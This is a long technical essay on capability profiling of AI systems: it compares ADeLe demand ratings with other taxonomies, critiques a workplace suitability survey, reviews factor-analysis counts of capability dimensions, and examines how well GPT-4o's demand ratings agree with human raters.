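Zhou and colleagues compared ADeLe with three simpler ways of rating tasks. Bloom's taxonomy, which teachers use to describe learning goals, has six levels: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Miller and Tang's taxonomy has six categories of use: summarisation, technical assistance, reviewing work, data structuring, generation and information retrieval. In the third method, GPT-4o rated the difficulty of each item from 1 to 5.

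GPT-4o supplied all the ratings, and the researchers trained the same kind of assessor on each set. The table gives the average AUROC on held-out items from tasks used in training, on new tasks, and on entirely new benchmarks. The supplement appears to swap the captions for the rivals' results on new tasks and new benchmarks, and the table corrects for this.

| Ratings available to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
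|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe, all 19 | 0.838 | 0.811 | 0.747 |
| ADeLe without the three extraneous dimensions | 0.827 | 0.798 | 0.731 |
| ADeLe, six most informative dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Bloom plus single difficulty rating | 0.765 | 0.748 | 0.706 |
| Miller and Tang plus single difficulty rating | 0.757 | 0.723 | 0.711 |
| Single difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Bloom | 0.659 | 0.618 | 0.582 |
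| Miller and Tang | 0.659 | 0.594 | 0.558 |

ADeLe does best in every column. Bloom's taxonomy and Miller and Tang's are weak baselines, though, because neither measures difficulty. Summarising a children's story and summarising a court ruling belong to the same category in Miller and Tang, and an "analysis" question in Bloom can be easy or very hard.

The single difficulty rating is a more serious alternative, because it takes almost no effort to collect and its AUROC on new benchmarks is within 0.05 of that of all 19 ADeLe ratings together. Giving GPT-4o a detailed rubric for general difficulty did not improve the rating, and AUROC on familiar tasks fell from 0.729 without the rubric to 0.704 with it. But a difficulty rating does not show whether a system failed because of weak logic or missing chemistry knowledge. The case for 18 dimensions is therefore fairly modest for predicting which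 questions a model will get wrong, and much stronger for explaining why it gets them wrong.

The six most informative ADeLe dimensions do nearly as well as the full set. They are logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, abstraction, identifying relevant information, knowing what one does not know, and unguessability. But the most informative dimensions vary between model families, so a reduced set chosen for one family could work badly for another. Logical reasoning, for example, ranks second for Meta's Llama models but is not in the top ten for the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The ranking also depends on the benchmarks, since mind modelling might well enter the top six in a battery with more social tasks.

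All these assessors learn from past results how much weight to give each rating. Zhou and colleagues also tried a formula that needs no such training and uses the capability levels directly. Like the capability-minus-demand model, it converts margins into chances of success, but separately for each dimension. It then averages these chances, together with one for guessing, giving extra weight to low values.

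With the same averaging rule for all three taxonomies, AUROC was 0.757 for ADeLe, 0.700 for Bloom and 0.671 for Miller and Tang. Calibration error varied more, from 0.106 for ADeLe to 0.234 for Miller and Tang and 0.477 for Bloom. Probabilities predicted from Bloom's levels differed from observed frequencies by about 48 percentage points on average. The comparison tests the numbers on the scales themselves, and it indicates that ADeLe's levels are imperfect but meaningful.

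The 18 capabilities in the workplace study cover much of what ADeLe left out. They include planning, empathy, navigation, object permanence and four kinds of memory. The researchers note that their list largely agrees with other recent ones, including the OECD's AI Capability Indicators and the list in *AI Extenders*. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because José Hernández-Orallo is an author of *AI Extenders*, the study by Tolan and colleagues, ADeLe and the workplace study. Those lists are more like revisions of one another than independent findings.

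### Asking employees what their work requires

The most direct way to check whether a list of capabilities covers real work would be to rate real work with the same rubrics. But for most jobs nobody has a collection of tasks to rate, and employees can hardly stop to rate everything they do. So the workplace researchers, whose project had support from the consulting firm Accenture, asked employees which capabilities mattered most.

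They recruited 125 people through companies and 414 through Prolific, a website for finding survey participants. They then removed people who did not finish, scored below 50% on a quiz about the capabilities or took less than ten minutes. This left 410 usable responses, 85 from companies and 325 from the website. The respondents came from six job domains:

- warehouses and logistics
- manufacture, maintenance and repair
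- numerical work, data and programming
- administration, organisation and planning
- customer service, marketing and human resources
- hospitality, sales and client care

Each respondent picked the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as problem solving, checking or building rapport. They ranked the five and reported how many hours a week they spent on each. After an introduction to the 18 capabilities, they imagined equipping a robot helper for each activity, chose the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those five.

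The researchers averaged the points over everyone who had rated an activity, counting a capability as zero if a respondent had not chosen it. Excluding the two capabilities on which the raters disagreed leaves 16, which account for about 93 of the 100 points.

Planning, semantic memory, working memory, language and procedural memory (memory for learned skills) received the most points for nearly every activity. The job domains differed mainly in which capabilities ranked below these five. Warehouse workers gave spatial reasoning and navigation 2.1 points more than the overall average, and people in hospitality and sales gave reasoning about other people's beliefs and wishes 1.7 points more. The correlation between the point tables for any two domains was between 0.53 and 0.77.

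A shared core like this is plausible, since most jobs involve knowing things, planning and talking to people. But the study's design probably exaggerates it, because the activities are so broad. "Problem solving", for example, covers fixing both a jammed conveyor belt and a faulty database. Respondents who have to pick five capabilities for such a broad activity will tend to pick general ones. More specific duties might produce more varied profiles, and the researchers did interview some experienced employees about three core duties each.

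### How well the two samples agree

Before combining the company and online responses, the researchers checked whether both groups described work in the same way. For each activity, they correlated the average points the two groups gave to the 16 capabilities. These correlations averaged 0.80. They were 0.99 for computer use and 0.96 for researching, but only 0.34 for tool use and 0.23 for coding, which about 20 people had rated.

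They also checked, for each capability, whether both groups considered it important for the same activities. The mean correlation was only 0.52. It was −0.19 for functional perception (recognising what an object or piece of information can be used for) and −0.07 for causal reasoning.

The researchers attribute the low figures to noise. They split each group in half at random, measured how well the halves agreed, and calculated the highest correlation between the groups that such noisy data would allow. On average, the observed correlations matched this maximum, so the company and online groups agreed about as well as two halves of the same group would. This is good evidence that the groups agree on the popular capabilities, but the data on the rarely chosen ones are too noisy to show whether they do.

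The check also provides little evidence about manual work, because only one usable company response came from warehousing and none came from manufacturing. More importantly, both groups answered the same questions by introspection. If people in general overlook something their work requires, both groups will miss it and still agree.

### From points to suitability scores

The researchers combined the points with the capability levels of the six AI systems. They turned the points for an activity into weights that add up to 1 and took the weighted average of a system's levels:

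suitability = *w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*₁₆*c*₁₆

Here *w* is the weight of a capability and *c* is the system's level on it. The formula gives the score on a logarithmic scale, which the study uses in its charts. The systems have levels on only eight merged dimensions, so several capabilities share a dimension. Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning all receive the same level, so the extra points warehouse workers gave to spatial reasoning have the same effect on the score as points given to planning.

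Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for all 18 activities, at about 4.1 to 4.6, and Gemini 3 Flash came second with 3.3 to 4.1. The other four systems had overlapping scores between 1.7 and 3.4. The order hardly changed across activities because the same few capabilities carry much of the weight in nearly every one. The main exceptions were social activities such as building rapport, where GPT-4o mini rose to the top of the lower four.

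These results somewhat weaken the practical case for the method. It is meant to match systems to tasks, but a company that looked only at the systems' average levels would have picked the same two systems for almost everything. The method would be more useful if the systems had very different strengths, or if the weights came from individual duties.

### Why importance is not demand

Importance weights describe how much each capability matters relative to the others, not how much of it a task requires. Because everybody divides 100 points among the capabilities, writing tomorrow's to-do list and scheduling a factory's production for a year could receive identical weights. A system would then get the same suitability score for both, even though it might manage the first easily and fail at the second.

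Suppose employees give 60 points to language and 40 to planning. A system at level 5 in language and level 1 in planning then has a suitability of 3.4, the same as a system at level 3.4 in both. If the activity requires level 3 in both, the first system falls two levels short on planning and will probably fail, while the second meets both demands. If the activity requires level 5 in language and level 1 in planning, the first system is the better choice. The suitability scores are the same in both cases because they don't take into account the levels the activity requires.

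A capability can also be necessary without seeming important. Respondents rarely chose object permanence or spatial reasoning, perhaps because people use them without noticing, and the limit of five choices made them even less likely to be chosen. Yet object permanence was the AI systems' weakest dimension. The study itself argues for profiling AI because systems may lack basic capabilities that every adult has and nobody thinks to mention. A survey of what employees consider most important is likely to miss these capabilities, and a system that lacks them can still get a high score.

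The ratings can also underestimate what an AI system can do. Human programmers rely on planning and procedural memory, but an AI system may write the same code by recognising familiar patterns, so it may succeed despite a low level on planning. The researchers also tested the models without tools, whereas a company might connect a model to software that tracks objects out of view, which would make up for poor object permanence.

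No AI system performed any of the 18 activities in the study, so the scores can't be checked against results. The researchers present the scores as a way to choose candidates for a trial and say that the scores don't give a probability of success. To test the scores, a company would have to try several systems on the same duties and see whether the higher-scoring ones did better work.

Until somebody does this, even the word "suitable" needs care. A case study of one company, with 35 usable responses, found that communicating and researching were the clearest opportunities for AI. The study separated more suitable activities from less suitable ones at the median suitability of the company's activities, averaged over the six systems. About half of the activities will always be above the median, even if the systems are bad at all of them.

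## Do the dimensions measure different things?

A list of dimensions can cover a task well and still include the same capability twice. If two of ADeLe's 18 scales measured the same thing, a system's profile would look more detailed than it is, and evaluators could waste time trying to explain a difference between the system's levels on those two scales that was only noise.

Two dimensions can differ in what they mean, in which test items demand them, and in which AI systems do well on them. Each kind of difference needs its own evidence, because two dimensions can differ in one way and not in the others. For example, logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science are clearly different concepts, since a puzzle about imaginary animals can require a lot of logic and no science. But the same items may demand both, because people who write hard chemistry questions often build hard reasoning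 into them. AI systems that are strong on one may also be strong on the other, because a developer who trains a larger model on more data usually improves both.

### What correlations between demands can show

Zhou and colleagues call two dimensions conceptually redundant if nobody could construct an item that is high on one and low on the other. This definition does not depend on how often the two occur together in existing benchmarks. To examine their own dimensions, they used GPT-4o's ratings of all 16,108 items to compute a Spearman correlation for each of the 171 pairs among the 18 scales and unguessability.

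Most of the correlations were low or moderate. The only two above 0.8 linked the scale for conceptualisation and abstraction to metacognition and to logical reasoning. Everyday knowledge and social-science knowledge often correlated negatively with the reasoning scales and with other areas of knowledge, presumably because a question about a historical event rarely includes a calculation.

The researchers argue that if the correlation between two dimensions is low, some items must have very different levels on each, so the dimensions are not redundant. They add that even a correlation of 0.8 leaves room for such items.

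The argument doesn't hold in general, because a rank correlation measures how similarly two scales order the items, not how far apart the levels are. Suppose every item has a level of 2 or 3 on both scales, with all four combinations equally common. The correlation is then 0, but no item is high on one scale and low on the other. This is a concern for verbal expression, where nearly all the ADeLe ratings are low.

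A high correlation is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't show how many items are high (4 or 5) on one scale and low (0 or 1) on the other. Suppose 80% of the 16,108 items have identical levels on two scales, spread evenly from 0 to 5, and the other 20% have unrelated levels with the same even spread. The correlation is 0.8, and about 700 items are high on one scale and low on the other. Suppose instead that one scale runs evenly from 1 to 4, and the other is equally often one level lower, the same or one level higher. The correlation is again about 0.8, but no items are high on one scale and low on the other. Counting the items at each pair of levels would show directly how many there are.

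Noise in the ratings also lowers correlations. The standard formula for this effect is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(*R*₁*R*₂)

where *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scales. If two scales measured exactly the same thing, each with a reliability of 0.6, their observed correlation would be only 0.6. It would count as moderate, and the scales would seem to be distinct.

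GPT-4o's ratings could also have made the correlations too high. If an item's general difficulty influenced its rating on every scale, the scales would rise together even where the specific demands did not. The abstraction and logic scales measure at least partly different things if GPT-4o's abstraction ratings match another model's abstraction ratings better than they match GPT-4o's own logic ratings. Zhou and colleagues also had the language model DeepSeek-V3 rate the battery, so the data for this check should already exist.

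The best evidence that two dimensions are different concepts is a pair of items, one high on the first dimension and low on the second, and the other the reverse. One item is not quite enough. The polygon problem, rated 5+ on logic and 1 on spatial reasoning, shows that a problem can require hard logic without much spatial reasoning, but every hard spatial problem might still need logic. A long syllogism would plausibly be high on logic and low on abstraction, and explaining what two unlike proverbs have in common would be the reverse. Such pairs are easy to write for most of the ADeLe scales. They are harder to imagine for abstraction and some of the metacognition scales, so the high correlations involving those scales are more suspect.

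### Merging sixteen capabilities into eight

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* merges capabilities to deal with co-occurring demands. Demanding items in its test battery tended to require many capabilities at once, so the statistical model had little basis for determining which one a system lacked.

The researchers first standardised each rater's ratings for each of the 16 capabilities they had kept, so that generous and strict raters would count equally. They then computed the correlation *r* between each pair of capabilities across the items and used 1 − *r* as the distance between them. A clustering procedure joined the closest capabilities step by step, and the researchers stopped it at a distance of 0.5, which left eight groups. An item's demand on a group is its average level across the capabilities in that group.

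Planning, procedural memory, mental simulation and spatial reasoning ended up in one group. They are different capabilities, since a person can know how to ride a bicycle but be bad at finding their way. The researchers say the merging reflects which demands occur together and not necessarily which capabilities are similar. A battery with more items about finding one's way, and fewer that mix it with planning, might well have kept spatial reasoning separate. The grouping also depends on the choice of 0.5 as the cutoff, and a stricter cutoff would probably have left more than eight groups.

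Averaging within a group can also hide large differences in what items require. An item that requires level 4 planning and none of the other three capabilities gets a group demand of 1, and so does an item that requires all four at level 1. A system that cannot plan would fail the first but might easily solve the second. No item in the merged battery reaches level 5. The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks, but averaging is probably part of the reason too.

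Even after the merging, the researchers could not estimate all eight capabilities independently. For each system, they measured how closely the uncertainty about one capability was tied to the uncertainty about another. Averaged across systems, the strongest tie was 0.73 for object permanence and 0.66 for instrumental reasoning, but only 0.23 for social cognition. For the first two, quite different combinations of capability levels would explain the test results about equally well, so differences between these two capabilities deserve little weight.

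*Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance* (2026) used a seven-dimension rubric, but two principal components, which are weighted combinations of the dimensions, accounted for 81.9% of the variance in the ratings. The main analysis therefore used only factual knowledge, language understanding and deductive reasoning. The paper kept all seven dimensions as a conceptual rubric, noting that a dimension can be conceptually important without varying independently in a particular collection of benchmarks.

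### How many dimensions prediction needs

If the ADeLe scales overlap, an assessor should perform almost as well without some of them. Zhou and colleagues trained assessors on several reduced sets. For one set, they merged the 19 dimensions into eleven broad ones by taking the highest level within each family. The five knowledge scales became one, as did the three metacognition scales, the two language scales, and the two scales for logical and quantitative reasoning.

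The table gives the average AUROC. The top row comes from the preprint, and the *Nature* figures differ from it by at most 0.001.

| Ratings available to the assessor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 dimensions | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Eleven broad dimensions | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Six selected dimensions | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Three extraneous dimensions only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

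Removing dimensions hurts calibration more than AUROC. On new benchmarks, the calibration error is 0.037 with all dimensions, 0.042 with the eleven broad ones, 0.056 with six and 0.089 with the three extraneous ones. Six ratings per item could be enough to rank questions by how likely a system is to fail them, but an evaluator who needs dependable probabilities has some reason to collect more.

The result for the six dimensions is probably slightly inflated, because the researchers selected them by their importance in assessors trained on data from all 20 benchmarks, including those later withheld for the new-benchmark test. A stricter test would repeat the selection each time benchmarks are withheld, using only the remaining ones.

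Adding dimensions can make predictions worse. For OpenAI's o1, AUROC on new benchmarks fell from 0.737 with the six selected dimensions to 0.710 with all 19. When the researchers added dimensions one at a time, starting with the most informative, the gains levelled off after about eight, especially on new tasks and benchmarks. They suspect that the assessor overfits, learning patterns peculiar to its training data, and expect that it could use more dimensions with a larger battery.

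AI systems may have more than six or eight capabilities, even if an assessor needs only that many ratings. If the demands for logic and abstraction always rise together in a battery, the assessor needs only one of the two ratings, whether or not the capabilities are the same. But if later items require a lot of one and little of the other, an assessor with only one rating can't distinguish the two demands. The shuffling test can also understate a dimension's importance. When two scales carry much the same information, the assessor can use one while the other is shuffled, so both look unnecessary.

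A construct can be real even if it ranks low for prediction, because the rank also depends on which models are tested. Knowledge of natural science is the fourth most informative dimension for the small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, but it is not among the top ten for the OpenAI or Llama models, even though the construct is the same in all three families. This is probably because the distilled models reason well for their size but know comparatively little, so more of their failures come from missing knowledge.

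A rating can also be useful for prediction without measuring a capability. Unguessability describes how hard a question is to guess, so systems can't differ in it. It is still one of the two most informative dimensions in all three families, because lucky guesses are common on multiple-choice questions.

### Counting factors across many models

Correlations between demands would be the same if no AI system had ever attempted the items. To find out whether systems that are strong on one capability tend to be strong on another, researchers have to compare many systems. They usually start from a table of scores with one row per model and one column per benchmark, and apply factor analysis, which explains the correlations between benchmarks by a few hidden quantities called factors:

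score = λ₁*f*₁ + λ₂*f*₂ + … + remainder

Here *f* is the model's position on a factor, and λ, the loading, is how strongly the benchmark depends on that factor. The remainder is specific to the benchmark. The researchers name each factor afterwards, by looking at which benchmarks have high loadings on it, rather than defining the factors in advance.

Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a single general factor. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026), which reviews this work, reports that the average correlation between the 12 tests was 0.73, and that a model's score on the general factor correlated at about 0.6 with its size, measured in parameters.

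Zhou and colleagues cite these two results to argue that factors change whenever new models are added to the sample. José Hernández-Orallo is an author of both ADeLe and the 2023 study, so this is partly a criticism of his own earlier work. The objection is reasonable, but these results are poor evidence for it because the two studies used different tests as well as different models, and either could have changed the number of factors.

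A better test keeps the benchmarks fixed and changes only the models. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) did this with four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, the first principal component explained 92% of the variance in scores. The share fell to 80% among seven models from the following months and to 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models appeared.

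The trend fits the objection, but the samples are tiny. With four models, at most three components can exist, so the first must explain at least a third of the variance even if the scores are random. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor. The trend could also have arisen because the later models were close to the maximum score on some of these benchmarks. The remaining differences between them would then be mostly noise, which would not correlate across benchmarks.

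ADeLe avoids this instability by profiling each system separately. But a single system's profile can't show whether two capabilities correlate across AI systems. ADeLe's correlations between demands also have a similar problem because, as the researchers acknowledge, they depend on which items are in the battery.

### Why recent studies find between one and eight

Studies from 2025 and 2026 disagree on the number of dimensions. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, found eight factors, with names such as long-document comprehension, social and ethical judgement, and graduate-level reasoning. *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) chose four dimensions after trying every number from one to twelve. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, retained five, while *A Neuropsychologically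 Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and Zhu's study each found one.

| Study | Data | Number of factors |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, 27 tasks | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 models, 44 tasks | 8 |
| *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* | Common benchmarks such as MATH and HellaSwag | 4 |
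| Kearns | Open LLM Leaderboard | 5, or 6 after controlling for model size |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations, 12 benchmarks | 1 |

The last two results are not fully independent, because both use scores from the same firm, Artificial Analysis. The factors a study finds also depend on which tests it includes. A collection with several tasks about whether one sentence follows from another can produce a factor for that skill, and one of the eight factors Maimon and colleagues found is "entailment and bias".

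Part of the disagreement also comes from the rule for deciding how many components to keep. Each component has an eigenvalue, which measures how much variance it explains, in units of one benchmark's variance. If 12 benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.79, the average in Zhu's data, the first eigenvalue would be 1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.7 out of 12. The actual value was 9.53, or 79.4% of the variance, and the second eigenvalue was 0.91.

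Kaiser's rule keeps components with an eigenvalue above 1. Parallel analysis, which Zhu used, keeps those whose eigenvalue exceeds what random data of the same size would usually produce, a threshold of 1.57 for the second component. Both rules leave one factor in Zhu's data. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with a requirement that the factors explain 85% of the variance. Zhu's first component explains less than 85%, but the first two together explain 87%, so the 85% requirement alone would have led to two factors. Maimon and colleagues do not claim to have found the one correct number of factors.

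A dominant factor can also exist alongside several smaller ones. Zhu reports that in Kearns's data, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the benchmarks shared, yet parallel analysis still suggested keeping five factors. The same scores can therefore be described in terms of one general capability or five capabilities.

### What a general factor means

A general factor can arise without a single ability inside the models, because newer and larger models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, reading and running scores would correlate strongly among children aged four to sixteen, because older children do better at both, but the correlation would be much weaker among children of the same age. When Kearns removed the part of each score that model size predicted, the average correlation between benchmarks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

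Zhu made the same kind of adjustment for release date, because developers no longer publish the size of most leading models. Release date alone explained about half of the variation in the main factor. After the adjustment, this factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the estimate was uncertain enough that the true fall could be zero. The adjustment removes real progress along with anything else that changed over time, so it does not show that the general factor is not real. It does suggest that scores from models released years apart will overstate how strongly two capabilities correlate among models released in the same month.

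Zhu also tested whether using more factors improves prediction. Four of the 12 benchmarks stand in for paid professional work or multi-step tool use, but they did not form a separate factor. He withheld each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either their plain average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically clear gain. With methods based on decision trees, which predicted less well overall, the average did better than the three factors. The three factors also helped to predict most of the other benchmarks, so the gain is not evidence of a separate capability for professional work. Still, a second or third dimension can be useful for prediction even when the usual rules retain only one factor.

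A single factor also does not mean that a system is equally good at everything. Factor analysis uses the differences between systems and ignores the average score on each test. The six systems in the workplace study had similar strengths and weaknesses, scoring far lower on object permanence than on semantic memory. If some systems had scored higher than others, but the gap between any two was the same on all eight capabilities, every correlation between capabilities would be 1 and a factor analysis would return one factor. A company that wanted a system to keep track of objects out of sight would still need to know that all six were weak at it.

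## Do people and language models agree when they rate tasks?

Capability profiles, benchmark profiles and predictions of success all start from demand ratings, which in ADeLe come from a single language model, GPT-4o. If another careful rater put the same items at different levels, the profiles would change too. On ADeLe's rubrics, GPT-4o's ratings typically differ from those of a small panel of people by about one level or less on a six-level scale. How good that agreement is depends partly on how we measure it.

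### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is exact agreement, the share of items that two raters place at the same level. Agreement within one level also counts items they place one level apart. Both figures can be high just because the raters use few of the levels. Two raters who use only levels 1 and 2 will be within one level of each other on every item, even if they haven't read the items.

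Weighted kappa corrects for this. It compares the raters' disagreement with what we would expect if each rater kept the same mix of levels but assigned them to items at random:

weighted kappa = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In a common version, the disagreement on an item is the squared difference between the two levels, so a gap of two levels counts four times as much as a gap of one. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

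The ADeLe researchers used a different index, r_WG, which works for any number of raters:

r_WG = 1 − *s*² / σ²

Here *s*² is the variance of the ratings for one item, and σ² is the variance of random ratings, with every level equally likely. On a six-level scale, σ² is (6² − 1)/12, or about 2.92. Suppose five people rate an item 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4. Their average is 3, and the squared deviations from it add up to 2. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of ratings, gives an *s*² of 0.5. So r_WG is 1 − 0.5/2.92, or about 0.83. The figure for a whole rubric is the average r_WG over its items.

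These measures can give conflicting results. Suppose two raters each place 10 of 100 items at level 2 and the rest at level 1, with no overlap between their level 2 items. They agree exactly on 80 items and are within one level on all 100, but their ratings correlate at about −0.11 because they never agree on which items are more demanding.

To calculate weighted kappa and r_WG, we divide the raters' average squared difference, here 0.20, by the average expected from random ratings, then subtract the result from 1. For kappa, the random average is 0.18, based on two raters who each give ten 2s at random, and the result is −0.11. For r_WG, it is 5.83, based on two raters who pick from all six levels at random, and the result is 0.97. The table adds two more imaginary pairs of raters.

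| Pair of raters | Exact | Within one level | r_WG | Weighted kappa | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 2s each, on different items | 80% | 100% | 0.97 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Each tosses a coin between 2 and 3 for every item | 50% | 100% | 0.91 | 0 | 0 |
| One always a level above the other, who spreads items evenly from 0 to 4 | 0% | 100% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 1 |

The raters who toss coins ignore the items and still reach an r_WG of 0.91. The last pair agree perfectly on which items are more demanding and differ only in the number at which they start the scale. An assessor could predict success equally well from either rater's levels, because it learns from past results how likely success is at each level. But a system's capability level would be about one higher on one rater's scale than on the other's.

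### Five people and 900 items

Zhou and colleagues randomly drew 50 items for each of the 18 rubrics, 900 in all, with at least three at every level. Five of the paper's authors rated them, with three people per item. Rating 50 items on one rubric usually took 30 to 60 minutes, so if they had split the work evenly, each person's 540 ratings would have taken between five and eleven hours.

Before any discussion, agreement among the people (r_WG) ranged from 0.70 for knowledge of social sciences to 0.91 for attention, verbal comprehension and knowledge of natural sciences, and averaged 0.83. The raters then met to reach consensus using the Delphi method, in which experts judge independently, then compare and revise their judgements. They discussed every item whose highest and lowest ratings were at least two levels apart until they agreed. For the other items they took the majority rating,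 which always existed because the three ratings covered at most two levels.

The meetings also showed why raters had disagreed. Some raters whose main everyday language was not English had misread a term. Some items were beyond a rater's knowledge, and cultural background influenced some of the knowledge ratings. In a few cases, a rater could not explain their own rating afterwards, possibly because they had been tired.

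The five human raters were all authors, which limits what these figures can show. They may well have known what a vague phrase was supposed to mean, because the team had revised the rubrics several times while testing them on human and AI raters. An evaluator at another organisation, who has only the written rubric, might agree less with these five. Giving the same 900 items to people outside the project would be a fairly cheap way to check this.

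### GPT-4o against the consensus

GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus ranged from 0.75 to 0.94 and averaged 0.86. The preprint describes this figure as r_WG in one place and as a Spearman correlation in another. The supplement to the *Nature* paper, where Zhou and colleagues list the values for all 18 rubrics, confirms that it is r_WG.

The difference matters because the same r_WG can occur with very different correlations. Between two raters, an r_WG of 0.86 means an average squared difference of about 0.82. If both raters spread their ratings evenly over all six levels, the correlation would be 0.86. If their ratings had the same average and a standard deviation of one level, it would be 0.59, and with a standard deviation of 0.8 it would be 0.36.

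ADeLe's sample deliberately included rare levels, so the correlations are probably towards the upper end of this range for most dimensions. The correlation for verbal expression is less clear. Its r_WG of 0.94 is one of the two highest, but GPT-4o and the people both gave the same level to 28 of its 50 items, which leaves little variation to correlate.

GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus (0.86) can't be compared directly with people's agreement with one another (0.83), because the consensus combines three ratings and a discussion. That removes much of the individual error, so almost anyone will agree better with the consensus than with a single person. If the consensus has a third of one person's error variance, as an average of three independent ratings would, a fourth person as accurate as the others would score about 0.89 against it. By this rough estimate, GPT-4o is a slightly worse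 rater than that fourth person would be.

That drawback may be acceptable, because the battery needed 289,944 ratings, which would take one person between 2,900 and 5,800 hours at the human raters' speed.

### Where GPT-4o and people differ

GPT-4o's lowest agreement with the consensus, 0.75, is on knowledge of applied sciences, which include medicine, law and engineering. On this rubric, people rated a question about what results from fertilisation 0, while GPT-4o rated it 4. For a question about how much the enthalpy of sulphur dioxide increases when it is heated, people settled on 2 and GPT-4o again gave a 4.

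These disagreements seem to be more about where biology and chemistry belong than about how hard the questions are. Both subjects fall under natural sciences, but doctors and engineers use them too. The consensus for applied sciences was 0 on 22 of the 50 items, and GPT-4o rated 10 of these higher, seven of them by at least two levels. Such errors don't cancel out over many items, because they all make the battery look more demanding in applied sciences than the people thought it was.

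Zhou and colleagues say they found no items that the people rated two or more levels higher than GPT-4o did. However, their chart for everyday knowledge appears to include at least two, one of which GPT-4o rated 0 and the people rated 3 or higher. Such large disagreements may still be rarer than those in which GPT-4o gave the higher rating.

### Other models and reshuffled answers

To see whether the results depend on GPT-4o, Zhou and colleagues repeated the ratings with DeepSeek-V3 and with Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model. They also took 200 multiple-choice questions from the battery, changed the order of the answer options and had GPT-4o rate them again. The table gives r_WG for some of the rubrics. The middle three columns each compare a model's ratings with the people's consensus, and the last compares GPT-4o's new ratings with its original ones.

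| Rubric | People, before discussion | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o after reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| Spatio-physical reasoning | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Mind modelling | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Knowledge of social sciences | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
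| Everyday knowledge | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Knowledge of formal sciences | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| Average of all 18 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

The supplement gives the small Llama model's average as 0.74, but the model's 18 values average 0.77. Both figures are fairly close to the larger models' averages, although the small model is far less capable. This may mean that applying a rubric is much easier than solving the problems. It may also mean that r_WG doesn't distinguish good raters from mediocre ones very well.

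The models are weak on different rubrics. DeepSeek-V3 does much better than GPT-4o on applied sciences, so the rubric's wording alone does not explain GPT-4o's trouble there. On formal sciences, GPT-4o does better than the other two models, which do worse on this rubric than on any other. Its overlapping examples about basic shapes make it easier for models to interpret the rubric differently. Averaging ratings from several models would probably remove some of these model-specific weaknesses.

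The order of the answer options does not affect what a question requires, so reshuffling them should not change the ratings. Zhou and colleagues describe the average r_WG of 0.92 as nearly perfect agreement, but the two imaginary coin-tossers reached 0.91. An r_WG of 0.92 corresponds to an average squared difference of about 0.5, which could mean that GPT-4o changed half of its ratings by one level, or an eighth of them by two levels. On everyday knowledge, where r_WG was 0.74, the typical change (the square root of the average squared difference) was about 1.2 levels.

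These changes are rating errors by any standard, because the task stayed the same. A simple remedy would be to rate each item several times with the options in different orders and average the ratings.

Rating errors are a particular problem for dominant slices, because an item enters a slice through its highest ratings. Suppose an item requires level 3 on all 18 dimensions, and the rater has a 10% chance of rating each dimension one level too high, independently of the others. There is then an 85% chance that at least one rating is a 4. The item will count as level 4 on that dimension, and a system that solves it will get credit for a harder task than it completed. The errors are probably not independent in practice, which would reduce this effect, but choosing items by their highest rating will still tend to select ratings that are too high.

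### Two models on a different set of rubrics

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* reports less reassuring evidence on agreement. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash independently rated 19,576 items on the study's 18 rubrics. Their ratings had rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.81 on 16 rubrics and at most 0.09 on the other two, which covered attention and inhibitory control, and prospective memory (remembering to do something later). The researchers dropped those two, on which the correlation and weighted kappa were both below 0.30.

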